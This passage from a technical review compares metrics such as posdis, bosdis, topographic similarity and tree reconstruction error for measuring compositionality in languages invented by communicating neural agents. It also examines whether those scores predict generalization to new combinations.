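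In another of their example languages, every message contains the symbol for the first attribute twice and the symbol for the second once, in varying order. This language has a bosdis of 1 and a posdis of 0.43. Its topographic similarity is 0.75, the same as that of a third language that is mostly positional, with a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13.

### Intermediate scores in a real protocol

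Protocols that agents invent rarely score close to 0 or 1. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed two of them in detail. Both described inputs with two attributes of 100 values each, using three-symbol messages and an alphabet of 100 symbols. One had a posdis of 0.70 and is the protocol mentioned earlier, in which one position resolves the ambiguities that the other two leave. The other had a posdis of 0.05. Both worked almost perfectly, including for new combinations of values.

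The table gives the mutual information, in nats, between each position and each attribute (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Full knowledge of an attribute corresponds to 4.6 nats.

| | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.70: attribute 2 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Position 2 | 0.19 | 4.16 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| Position 3 | 4.44 | 0.13 | 2.16 | 1.77 |

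(Random labels would give about 0.6 nats in every cell by chance, because each symbol would meet each value only about once.)

The researchers tested how much the receiver relied on each position by keeping the symbols in that position and shuffling the others across messages. In the first protocol, the receiver got attribute 1 right 89% of the time from position 3 alone, and attribute 2 right 68% of the time from position 2 alone. Adding position 1 raised each figure to 100%. In the second protocol, the receiver got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time from any single position.

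A person with a dictionary for position 3 of the first protocol could probably do about as well as the receiver did, and would know half of the meaning most of the time. The second protocol has no such partial dictionary. This is the strongest argument for using posdis as a guide to readability, although the evidence comes from a network's answers. The table is also more useful to a reader than the average, since it shows which position to learn first. Bailey and colleagues describe a similar display by Vithanage and colleagues, a heat map of how informative each position is about each attribute.

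### How weakly the scores agree

If all three scores measure compositionality, they should rank protocols in roughly the same order. Chaabouni and colleagues computed Spearman correlations over all runs in which the agents mastered their task.

| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Topographic similarity and posdis | 0.08 |
| Topographic similarity and bosdis | 0.38 |
| Posdis and bosdis | 0.31 |

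All three correlations are statistically significant, which they call "reassuring", but significance only shows that the correlations are unlikely to be exactly zero. At a correlation of 0.08, a protocol's rank on topographic similarity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in its rank on posdis. The figures for the other two pairs are about 14% and 10%.

The three scores don't seem to be noisy measurements of one underlying trait. In the simplest such model, the correlation between two scores is the product of their correlations with the trait. The square of bosdis's correlation with the trait would then be 0.38 × 0.31 / 0.08, or about 1.5, but it can't exceed 1. This calculation is rough, and the model would just fit if the lowest correlation were 0.12 instead of 0.08. But bosdis would then have to be a perfect measure of compositionality, even though it gives Language 1 a score of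 0.

The researchers also found that topographic similarity and bosdis both fall as the number of possible messages grows, although a good measure of a language's structure should not depend on the size of the channel. Since the correlations combine results from runs with different alphabets and message lengths, this shared sensitivity, rather than structure, could account for part of the 0.38.

The scores seem to detect different kinds of regularity. If so, a low correlation between them is not a defect, but "high compositionality" means little unless the researcher says which score was high. For the same reason, if people learned protocols with a high posdis faster, we could infer very little about topographic similarity. According to Bailey and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues found that posdis, bosdis and topographic similarity could together identify the compositional languages in their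 hand-built set, but that each had its own failures.

### Residual entropy

Residual entropy deals with words of several symbols by looking for the words. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, introduced it for agents that wrote in zeros and ones. With only two symbols, no single symbol could stand for one of ten values. Their score divides the message positions into groups, one for each attribute, and computes how much uncertainty about each attribute remains for a reader who sees only its group:

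residual entropy = average over attributes of H(attribute | its group of positions) / H(attribute)

The final score is the lowest value over all possible groupings, and it runs from 0 (most compositional) to 1 (least). The agents had to communicate six attributes of ten values each, which makes a million possible inputs. Twenty binary digits are enough to give every input its own label, but a compositional code needs 24, because each of the six attributes takes four digits. As expected, residual entropy reached 0 only when the messages had room for the compositional code.

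Searching all the groupings is slow because, with five attributes and messages of 20 symbols, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign positions to attributes. Perkins therefore used a shortcut that assigns each position to the attribute it is most informative about, which takes only 100 mutual-information values in the same example. Perkins subtracts the result from 1, so that higher scores mean more compositional codes, and calls it human compositional entropy. The name reflects the hypothesis that people can use codes whose words are separate groups of symbols, but the calculation uses no human data.

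A search over so many groupings can also find structure where there is none. When Perkins applied the exhaustive version to ten-symbol binary messages for 25 meanings, every language scored a perfect 0, including one with random labels. The random labels scored 0.57 with the shortcut. With a larger alphabet and shorter messages, they scored 0.50 under the exhaustive version, still well short of 1. Language 3 shows the same weakness on a small scale. Its residual entropy is 0 because either position identifies the whole meaning, but any random code in which no letter repeats within a position would also score 0.

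### Context independence

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed an earlier measure of the link between symbols and meanings. Their sender had to tell a receiver what to do in a small grid world, such as collecting two yellow blocks. For each concept c (yellow, two), they found the symbol v that points to it most strongly and multiplied two probabilities:

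context independence = average over concepts of p(v | c) × p(c | v)

The probability of the symbol given the concept falls if the language has synonyms for the concept, and the probability of the concept given the symbol falls if the symbol has other meanings. Peters and colleagues note that context independence may be too strict for languages with many synonyms. The probabilities come from a method used in early machine translation to align words across languages. This method ignores word order, so context independence is closer to bosdis than to posdis.

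One of their protocols, which covered five colours and three numbers with an alphabet of ten symbols, scored 0.74. Yellow was 7, red 2, maroon 4, grey 5 and blue 8, while one was 6, two was 0 and three was 3, so "two red" was 2,0. This eight-entry dictionary gives the most common message for 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions are "two blue", which is just 8, "three grey", which is 1, and "three blue", which is 9. A person could learn all this in a few minutes. A fixed code of random symbol strings scored between 0.09 and 0.17. Bogin and colleagues warn that such comparisons are only fair between setups with the same number of symbols and concepts.

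Some researchers treat context independence as evidence of how well people understand messages. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) says that higher context independence allows blind users to interpret messages consistently in different situations. That is plausible, because people need only a dictionary to interpret a one-to-one code. But the formula uses only the frequencies of messages and concepts, so a higher score can't by itself show that blind users understand more.

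### Finding the words first

In most of these experiments, the alphabet is large enough for every value to have its own symbol. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) gave their agents only eight characters to describe attributes with up to 42 values, in messages nine characters long. The agents therefore had to combine meaningless characters into meaningful units, as human languages do.

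Bosdis computed on single characters is nearly useless here. The researchers built an artificial language that strings together a fixed word for each value, and its bosdis was only 0.076. So they split the messages into units before computing the score, using two methods. The first places a boundary where the next character becomes harder to predict, because characters usually get easier to predict as a word goes on and harder at the start of a new one. The second, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new unit. They then divided the bosdis of the units by the bosdis of the characters. A ratio above 1 should mean that the units are closer to words than the characters are.

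For the artificial language, the ratio averaged 4.9 with the first method and 7.8 with byte-pair encoding. For an equally regular language whose words were interleaved, it was 0.5 and 0.8. The same pattern appeared in 50 samples of verb forms from Spanish and 50 from Arabic, where the vowels of a verb form are often interleaved with the consonants of its root. About three quarters of the Spanish samples had a ratio above 1 with either method. Only 8% of the Arabic samples did with the first method, and none with byte-pair encoding. Arabic speakers understand their verbs, so a low ratio may only show that the words are not made of neighbouring characters.

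A high ratio is not conclusive either. Random messages had an average ratio of 8.3 with byte-pair encoding, higher than the perfectly regular language's. Their character-level bosdis was about 0.001, so a tiny chance increase can produce a large ratio. Gilberti and colleagues advise against relying on the ratio's size. The agents' protocols had average ratios above 1 in all four settings with byte-pair encoding, which Gilberti and colleagues take as evidence of meaningful units. This is more convincing than it would be for random messages, because the protocols' character-level scores were well above zero (0.21 to 0.66). Still, the two scores would be easier to interpret side by side than as a ratio.

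Splitting doesn't help with units that express several attributes at once. The Spanish ending *-amos* marks first person, plural and present tense together, so even a perfect split leaves a unit that carries information about three attributes. Posdis is even harder to combine with splitting, because messages of equal length can contain different numbers of units. The researchers computed it on single characters only and left it out of their results because it showed no useful trends.

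### An entropy-based score for single messages

*Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this type in simulated chains of networks that learn a language from one another. Meanings and messages are both strings of binary digits. For each meaning digit, the score finds the message digit that leaves the least uncertainty about it. If two meaning digits have the same best match, the one with the better fit keeps it and the other gets the worst possible value. The score is 1 minus the average uncertainty. This is stricter than residual entropy, which allows a group of positions for each attribute.

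De Ponte and colleagues also computed a version for single meanings, which shows how closely each message follows the general pattern of the language. When some meanings came up much more often than others, the average approached 1 after about 30 generations, but the messages for the most frequent meanings took longer to become regular. They compare this to English, where the common verb "to be" is irregular and the rarer "to research" is not. For a person learning such a language early in the chain, the average over all meanings would overstate how regular it is, because the irregular messages are the ones they would meet most often.

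## Tree reconstruction error

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) tests for compositional structure more directly than topographic similarity and the disentanglement scores, which measure statistical traces of it. The evaluator tries to rebuild all of the agents' messages from a dictionary of parts and a rule for combining them, then measures how far the result is from the originals. A lower error means a more compositional language. Andreas proposed TRE because existing methods either relied on researchers' own reading of the messages or suited only one kind of problem.

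### Rebuilding a language from its parts

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a derivation for each input, which lists its basic concepts (primitives) and the order in which they combine. A red circle has the derivation ⟨red, circle⟩. A scene with two objects has a nested one, such as ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩. The nesting forms a tree, which gives the score its name.
2. Give each primitive a dictionary entry, and leave the entry blank for now.
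3. Choose a rule, written ∗, that combines two entries into one.
4. Choose a distance δ between messages, which is zero only if they are identical.
5. Fill in the dictionary so that the rebuilt messages come as close as possible to the real ones. The average distance that remains is the TRE.

In symbols, f(x) is the agents' message for input x, D(x) is the derivation of x, and η_i is the entry for primitive i. The rebuilt messages f̂ and the error are

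f̂(i) = η_i for a primitive i
f̂(⟨d, d′⟩) = f̂(d) ∗ f̂(d′)
TRE = minimum over all dictionaries η of the average of δ( f(x), f̂(D(x)) )

In Language 2, the messages for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. If the rule is to write the colour's entry and then the shape's, the entries red = *a*, blue = *b*, circle = *c* and square = *d* reproduce all four messages. With distance measured as the number of wrong symbols, the error is 0.

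Andreas proves that the error is zero for every input only if the chosen rule, applied to the parts, produces exactly the right message. Languages that are regular apart from some exceptions have a small error. Each message also has its own error, which shows where the exceptions are. In Bogin and colleagues' protocol for colours and numbers, for example, the error would fall on the three combinations that don't fit the dictionary. A person learning the protocol could use those errors as a list of irregular forms.

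The hard part is finding the best dictionary. If the messages are vectors, a computer can improve the entries step by step, as it does when training a network. Symbols can't be changed in small steps, so Andreas lets an entry contain fractions of a symbol at each position.

### How the choice of rule decides the result

Suppose the rule is to write one part after the other in a fixed order. Languages 1 and 2 then have an error of 0. In Language 3 (*ac, da, cb, bd*), no letter appears twice in the same position. A dictionary entry that gives *a* as the first letter for red is right for the red circle but wrong for the red square, and every other entry has the same problem. Half of the symbols are wrong, an error of 1 per message. This is the highest error possible in a world this small, although Language 3 is easy to read. Language 4 (*aa, bb, ab, ba*) has an error of 0.5 if the shape comes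 first, because its first letter gives the shape.

The rule could instead add up symbol counts and ignore the order of the symbols. Languages 1, 2 and 3 then all have an error of 0. In Language 3, for example, red contributes an *a*, blue a *b*, circle a *c* and square a *d*. In Language 1, however, *ab* and *ba* contain the same letters, so the counts don't distinguish a red square from a blue circle. Language 4 still has an error of 0.5 because no fixed contribution for "square" is right for both colors. Changing a circle to a square replaces two *a*'s with two *b*'s if the object is red, but leaves the counts unchanged if it is blue.

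If any rule is allowed, one that just looks up each pair reproduces all four languages perfectly, so the evaluator has to restrict the rule in advance, as Andreas warns. Andreas sometimes fixes the rule completely and sometimes learns a few of its parameters along with the dictionary.

Even with a sensible rule, an error of 0 means only that someone with the dictionary could write the language, not that they could read it. For example, the version of Language 2 in which *c* means both circle and square has an error of 0, and so does a language that uses *aa* for everything.

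Andreas proves a one-way link between tree reconstruction error and topographic similarity, but it has the same gap. If the rule rebuilds every message to within ε, then under certain conditions on the distance, two messages are at most as far apart as the number of edits between their derivations, plus 2ε. Similar meanings must therefore get similar messages, but very different meanings may get the same message. For example, in a language that names sums by their results, 2 + 6 and 5 + 3 are both "8".

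A TRE value is also hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the distance function and the type of message, and because some representations are easier to break down than others regardless of what they represent. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the TRE by the TRE for randomly assigned attributes. A ratio well below 1 means that the real attributes explain the representations better than arbitrary ones do.

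### Ratings of English phrases

In one experiment, Andreas compared the error with human judgement, using two-word English compounds that people had rated from 0 to 5 for compositionality. "Graduate student" got a high rating and "gravy train" a low one. Software learned a 100-number vector for each word and each compound from 250 million words of newspaper text, treating each compound as a single word. Andreas combined the word vectors by adding them. If a compound means roughly what its two words suggest, its vector should point in about the same direction as the sum of theirs.

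The correlation between the error and the ratings was −0.34. It was expected to be negative, because a lower error should go with a higher rating. The phrases "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. These examples are convincing, but the correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

Part of it may come from phrase frequency. Liu and Neubig (2022) point out in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* that people rated more frequent phrases higher in this set and in similar ones. A score could therefore agree with the ratings by tracking frequency. Liu and Neubig built a new set that matches each idiom with phrases of the same grammatical pattern and about the same frequency, such as "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies". Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases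 on a scale from 1 to 3.

Liu and Neubig then computed the same kind of error for the internal vectors of four language models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They fitted several rules on 823,000 phrases, and the best was usually a weighted sum of the two parts' vectors plus a constant. This predicted the phrases' vectors fairly well, but the errors mostly didn't match the human ratings. Liu and Neubig conclude that the models may not properly distinguish idioms from ordinary phrases. The error may also be a poor measure of what people mean when they call a phrase compositional, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

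Neither comparison tests how well people can read an unknown protocol. The raters already knew English. They understood "nest egg" but gave it a low rating because its meaning doesn't follow from "nest" and "egg". Someone faced with a machine-invented protocol knows none of its words. The ratings also cover phrases within one language, whereas a test of intelligibility has to compare whole languages. *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality* (2023) remarks that compositionality is, strictly speaking, a property of a language and not of a phrase. The correlation of −0.34 is some evidence that TRE detects what people recognise as compositional, but it isn't evidence about whether people learn low-error protocols faster.

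### A hundred pairs of agents

Andreas also applied the score to invented protocols. The sender received a pair of objects, each with two attributes, and wrote a message of four symbols from an alphabet of 16. The receiver had to name the attributes of both objects, with partial credit for partly correct answers. A third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents from different random starting points.

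Simple addition would not do as the rule here. It would give the same result for a green square with a blue triangle as for a green triangle with a blue square, because both contain the same four primitives. Andreas instead used

θ ∗ θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′

where θ and θ′ are the two parts, and A and B are tables of numbers learned along with the dictionary. The tables can move symbols to different positions in the message but can't replace one symbol with another.

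Protocols with a lower error generalized better, in the sense that the agents' reward fell less from familiar pairs to new ones (r = 0.50). But they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between error and reward), mainly because many of them were trivial. A sender that writes the same message for every input has a perfectly regular language and does equally badly on familiar and new pairs. Among the runs that earned more than half of the possible reward on new pairs, the correlations were 0.6 and 0.38 respectively, so trivial protocols don't fully explain either one.

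Two of the protocols earned nearly the same rewards, 0.78 and 0.75 on familiar pairs and 0.61 and 0.59 on new ones, but their errors were 4.30 and 2.96. A wrong symbol adds 2 to the distance that Andreas used, so these errors correspond to roughly 2 and 1.5 wrong symbols per four-symbol message. Even with the more regular protocol, a reader would be unable to tell some pairs apart, because it used *jbbb* for a red square with either a blue circle or a blue square, and *jbjj* for a red square with either a blue triangle or a blue star.

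A similar pattern appeared in an experiment without messages. Andreas trained a network to recognise visual concepts, such as "digit 8 on a black background", from two example images, and tracked the TRE of its internal representations. The error was low at first, rose, and then fell. It correlated with the amount of information the representations carried about the images (r = 0.70 over ten training runs). The early low values came from representations that hardly distinguished one input from another. TRE is therefore only informative alongside a measure of how much the messages convey.

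### Korbak and colleagues' nine languages

Korbak and colleagues tested the scores on languages they had built, so they knew the structure of each one. They call a language trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its parts, as "blue circle" means things that are both blue and circles. In a non-trivially compositional language, the parts combine in some other way, as in "not a circle", because there is no set of "not" things that could overlap with circles.

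Their world had 25 colours and 25 shapes, with changes for two of the languages. One language was trivially compositional, six were non-trivially compositional, and two were not compositional. The examples below come from the smaller samples they print.

| Language | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | hf | hi | jf | One letter for each colour and shape |
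| Order-sensitive | dd | da | cd | Colours and shapes share letters, and position tells them apart |
| Negation | ax | a!x | cx | *x* means square (or "box"), and *!x* means "not square", so circle |
| Context-sensitive | ec | eh | dc | The sender drops a letter if the receiver needs only the colour or only the shape |
| Entangled | ii | jd | dd | The letters stand for the difference and sum of a colour number and a shape number |
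| Rotated | di | ef | bf | Also a difference and a sum, but the count never wraps round |
| Diagonal | dd | jj | jd | The first letter gives the sum, and the second how it divides between colour and shape |
| Holistic | ia | hj | gc | A random pair of letters for each meaning, without repeats |
| Random | fj | eg | bh | Random letters, so two meanings can share a message |

They computed seven scores: TRE, topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis, context independence, generalization and conflict count. To measure generalization, they trained a receiver network on 80% of the messages and tested it on the rest. Conflict count, which Kuciński, Kołodziej and Miłoś introduced in 2020, assigns each message position to one attribute, finds the usual meaning of each symbol there, and counts the exceptions. It only works if messages have as many symbols as there are attributes, so it was undefined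 for the negation and context-sensitive languages.

Almost all the scores rated the trivial language high and the holistic and random ones low. They did much worse on the six in between.

| Score | Result on the six non-trivially compositional languages |
|---|---|
| Topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis, context independence, conflict count | Recognised only the simplest forms, such as negation and order-sensitivity, and missed the rest |
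| Generalization | Low for negation, context-sensitive, entangled, rotated and diagonal |
| TRE with a linear rule | High compositionality for all six |

TRE was the only score that classified all nine languages correctly. Korbak and colleagues suggest that generalization may have been low because the receiver network was too weak for these languages, rather than because of a fault in the languages.

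The formulas show why some of the scores failed. In the entangled, rotated and diagonal languages, each letter carries as much information about the colour as about the shape, so posdis is exactly 0. Bosdis is 0 for the order-sensitive language, as it is for Language 1. In the printed samples of five colours and five shapes, topographic similarity is 1 for the order-sensitive language, 0.10 for the diagonal one, and −0.35 for the entangled and rotated ones. The score is negative because two objects that share a colour or a shape always have messages that differ in both letters, while some objects with nothing in common share a letter. Bailey and colleagues note that context independence is lower for languages that use negation.

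Korbak and colleagues attribute these failures to the scores' designers treating trivial compositionality as the standard case. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) also describes the field as often relying on too simple a notion of compositionality, in which units of meaning combine arbitrarily, and recommends that researchers draw more on linguistics.

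### Why the linear rule worked, and where it would fail

It may seem odd that a linear rule can reproduce a code based on sums and differences when the letters are arbitrary. In Korbak and colleagues' version of TRE, the rebuilt message is a set of preferences among the possible symbols at each position. The colour and the shape each contribute to every symbol's preference, and the rule adds the two contributions. Suppose the colour has number d₁, the shape has number d₂, and the letters are numbered too. If the preference for letter s is

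2s·d₁ + 2s·d₂ − s²

then the highest preference always goes to the letter with the number d₁ + d₂. Each term depends on the colour or the shape but never on both, so the linear rule can learn it.

This only works if the count doesn't wrap round. The printed sample of the entangled language has ten letters for five colours and five shapes, and no two differences or sums wrap onto the same letter. In Kharitonov and Baroni's original code, the count does wrap, and each symbol appears exactly once with every value. Knowing one value therefore doesn't favour any symbol, so the rule has nothing to add up. The best it can do is treat all 31 symbols as equally likely. This gives a higher error than random labels would, because random labels have accidental imbalances that the rule can use. The second letter of Language 4 is the smallest example of the same problem.

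Using a more flexible rule did not help. Korbak and colleagues also tried plain addition, which gave results similar to the linear rule's, and a small neural network with 50 hidden units. The network could reproduce even the random and holistic languages, so its error was too low for them, and it was too high for the context-sensitive language. The simpler rules had worked on all three.

None of the nine languages has synonyms or free word order, so the test doesn't show how TRE scores languages that do. Language 3 suggests that the score would depend on the rule.

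More basically, these results are a limited guide to intelligibility because a language can be compositional and still be hard for people to understand. TRE correctly puts the negation language and the entangled language in the same class, since both are compositional by Korbak and colleagues' definition. But a person could quickly learn that *a!x* means a blue thing that isn't square. To read the entangled language, they would have to discover a hidden numbering of the colours, shapes and letters, and then solve two equations for every message. The low scores that some metrics gave the entangled language understate its compositionality, but they may better reflect how hard it would be to read.

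### What the evaluator has to know in advance

Bailey and colleagues call TRE and its relatives "the most direct and reliable way to measure compositionality" when they can be used. These measures require more prior knowledge than the other scores, because the evaluator has to supply the attributes of each input, the order in which they combine, and a suitable set of rules. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a red ball on a brown table, where "red" has to combine with "ball" before the ball combines with the table.

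Korbak and colleagues could supply all this because they had designed the languages. For the context-sensitive language, the derivation included which attribute the receiver needed. Without that information, a blue square would have had three messages (*e*, *c* and *ec*), and no rule could have predicted which one the sender would use. With an invented protocol, an evaluator may not know that such a factor exists. TRE also assumes that the structure of the inputs is known, as Peters and colleagues stress. Andreas calls doing without known derivations the most immediate open problem, because the evaluator would then have to infer the grammar at the same time as the dictionary.

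Mu and Goodman extended the idea in 2021 to inputs defined by logical combinations, such as "blue and not square". As Bailey and colleagues describe it, the method trains a small language model to produce the agents' messages for each basic concept, and other networks to perform AND, OR and NOT on those messages. It then compares the combined output with the sender's message. This covers more kinds of meaning but still needs a list of concepts. Andreas's warning about rules that are too free also applies here, since every part is a trained network.

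Bailey and colleagues also ask whether a language that is compositional to write is compositional to read, which matters for human readers. Korbak and colleagues measured how well a rule can generate the messages, which does not answer this question. In the version of Language 2 with one letter for both shapes, a rule can generate every message, but a reader cannot tell which shape a message refers to.

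For practical reasons, TRE has not replaced topographic similarity and generalization, the two measures that Bailey and colleagues recommend. Gilberti and colleagues accept that topographic similarity and bosdis miss non-trivial compositionality, and respond by adding measures of how words are combined.

*Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, which Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le presented at a conference in Leiden in 2024, describes a dataset that may lead to a larger test of the scores. It contains referential games and grammars that generate messages for them. The grammars range from minimally to highly compositional, so researchers can check whether a score rises with the degree of structure, not only whether it separates the extremes. Some grammars include case marking (endings that show a word's role in the sentence) and words with several meanings. The abstract lists topographic similarity,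 posdis and bosdis as the usual scores but doesn't mention TRE. It describes the work as ongoing, and the team does not appear to have published any results since.

### All the scores for the four miniature languages

The table lists the scores for Languages 1 to 4. Context independence is given in Korbak and colleagues' simplified form, which depends only on whether a message contains a symbol. TRE is the number of wrong symbols per message, using whichever order of parts fits the language better. Language 3's perfect conflict count, like its residual entropy, reflects only that no letter appears twice in the same position.

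| Score | Best value | Language 1: aa, ab, ba, bb | Language 2: ac, ad, bc, bd | Language 3: ac, da, cb, bd | Language 4: aa, bb, ab, ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | −0.5 |
| Posdis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bosdis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Residual entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conflict count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
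| TRE, parts in a fixed order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TRE, symbol counts added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TRE, any rule allowed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

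## Whether the scores predict generalization to new combinations

Someone who knows the words "blue" and "triangle" can understand "blue triangle" without having heard the phrase before. This is a common reason for wanting compositional protocols, and Lazaridou and Baroni note that much work in the field assumes agents cannot generalize without them. If so, agents whose protocols score higher should be more accurate on new combinations. Experiments with networks have found results ranging from no correlation to a correlation of about 0.8.

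### Four settings out of 141

In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on the reconstruction game, in which the receiver names every attribute of the input from the message alone. The agents trained on a random 90% of the possible inputs and were tested on the other 10%. For example, they might see blue triangles and red circles in training, but no blue circles until the test. The researchers varied the number of attributes and values, the message length and the alphabet, usually with ten runs per setting. They measured generalization only in runs where the agents got more than 99.9% of the training inputs right.

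Test accuracy rose with the number of possible inputs (rank correlation 0.86). With two attributes of 10 values each, the agents got none of the new combinations right, and with 100 values each they got nearly all of them. Larger worlds also supply more training examples, so the researchers also ran tests with the number of inputs fixed at 10,000. Accuracy on new combinations then fell from 92.7% with 100 values per attribute to 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200. In the largest world, agents saw each value with only about a quarter of its possible partners, which gave them less evidence that the two attributes were separate.

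Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no relationship between the compositionality scores and test accuracy. They correlated topographic similarity (topsim), posdis and bosdis with test accuracy, separately for each of 141 settings. Only 4 settings had any correlation that was significant at p < 0.01. Topsim was significant in three settings, posdis in three and bosdis in one. That makes seven significant results out of 423 tests, compared with about four expected by chance.

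This result doesn't rule out a modest link. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at that level, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be significant in only about one setting in ten. Languages that generalized also appeared only in worlds with at least 625 inputs, which were six of the eleven tested, so the other five had little successful generalization for a score to predict. A true correlation of 0.8 would still have been significant in dozens of settings, so the experiment does rule out a link that strong under these conditions.

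In the runs with two attributes of 100 values and three-symbol messages, agents with very low scores could handle new combinations almost perfectly. Among the runs with test accuracy above 98%, posdis ranged from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim from 0.11 to 0.64.

### When a high score does predict success

Low scores didn't imply failure, but no run in that setting had both a high score and low accuracy. To check this more widely, Chaabouni and colleagues took all the languages that scored above 0.5 from successful training runs in every setting and counted how many reached a test accuracy above 0.80.

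| Score above 0.5 | Share with test accuracy above 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Posdis | 0.90 |
| Bosdis | 0.50 |
| Topsim | 0.11 |

They conclude that compositionality is not necessary for generalization, but that its strongest form, posdis, is sufficient. "Sufficient" slightly overstates the result, because one in ten high-posdis languages still did not generalize well.

The low figure for topsim may be due more to the size of the worlds than to the score itself. Topsim falls as the number of possible messages grows, so languages with a high topsim probably came mostly from small worlds, where agents didn't generalize whatever their language was like. Within the single large world described above, high topsim never occurred with low accuracy either. Mixing worlds of different sizes could also inflate the figure for posdis, if high values were more common in large worlds. A fair comparison would need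 these shares for each size of world.

### How a partly regular language copes

The two protocols examined earlier, with posdis scores of 0.70 and 0.05, come from that large world, and both were more than 99% accurate on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues tested each position alone, and also shuffled the symbols in one position across all the messages while leaving the other two unchanged. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still right.

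| Shuffled position | Posdis 0.70: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.70: attribute 2 | Posdis 0.70: both | Posdis 0.05: attribute 1 | Posdis 0.05: attribute 2 | Posdis 0.05: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

In the first protocol, position 1 resolves the ambiguities that the other two positions leave. Each attribute has 100 values, but the sender used only 96 different symbols in position 2 and 98 in position 3, so some symbols had to stand for more than one value. When one of these symbols was a poor clue to its attribute, the symbol in position 1 tended to be a better one. Chaabouni and colleagues compare this to human language, where many words are ambiguous and the rest of the phrase settles the meaning.

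The second protocol might have a structure that the scores can't detect. Synonyms would lower topsim, but they can't be the whole explanation, because each position would still belong to one attribute, and shuffling a position affected accuracy on both. Rearranging the symbols within each message cut accuracy to 4% or less on either attribute, which suggests that the protocol doesn't just have free word order. This evidence is weaker, because a network may fail on an unfamiliar order even if a person with a dictionary would not. The remaining possibility is a rule that combines several symbols at once, as in Kharitonov and Baroni's arithmetic code. Such a rule would apply to new combinations as well as old ones, but Chaabouni and colleagues did not find one, and they describe the way this protocol uses order as "inscrutable".

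Generalization, the other measure that Bailey and colleagues recommend, would therefore be a poor proxy for readability. The two protocols score the same on it, although people could write a partial dictionary only for the first.

### A value seen in only three examples

With a random 90/10 split of 10,000 inputs, agents see each value with about 90 of its 100 possible partners. Auersperger and Pecina (2022) argue in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that this is the wrong test, because compositionality should help most when a learner has very few examples. People can often use a new word after hearing it once or twice.

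They repeated the game with the same two attributes of 100 values but made the value 0 rare. It appeared in only three training inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used the other 196 inputs that contain a 0, such as (0, 57). An easier test used new combinations of ordinary values. They compared the original agents with agents whose networks had an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on individual parts of a sequence. They ran each type 20 times.

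| Average result | Original agents | Agents with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary new combinations | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on new combinations with 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Posdis | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topsim | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bosdis | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run with a low posdis or topsim succeeded on the hard test, and many runs with high scores failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for good generalization, the reverse of the 2020 conclusion. The pattern is reversed for bosdis, where the agents that never succeeded had the higher score.

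When receivers failed, they usually got the ordinary value right but replaced 0 with another value, always the same one for a given position. Runs therefore clustered near 0, 0.5 and 1, depending on whether the agents could handle 0 in neither position, one or both. A person reading messages from a run near 0.5 would find one attribute reliable and the other predictably wrong.

The experiment does show that a random split can hide large differences between agents. It is less convincing about the scores, because the two types of agent differ in their networks as well as in their languages. In a separate experiment, Auersperger and Pecina trained receivers on hand-written messages with a fixed symbol for each value. The original receiver averaged only 0.44 on new combinations with 0, against 1.00 for the receiver with attention. Half or more of the original agents' trouble could therefore come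 from a receiver that makes poor use of structure even when it is there. (Making that receiver smaller raised its result to 0.81.)

They also computed the scores on the hard test inputs. A sender with no consistent way of expressing 0 will score badly on those inputs, and its receiver will fail on them for the same reason. A fairer test would be to compute the scores from the training messages, as Chaabouni and colleagues did, and then check whether they predict success with 0.

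### Agents that see very little of their world

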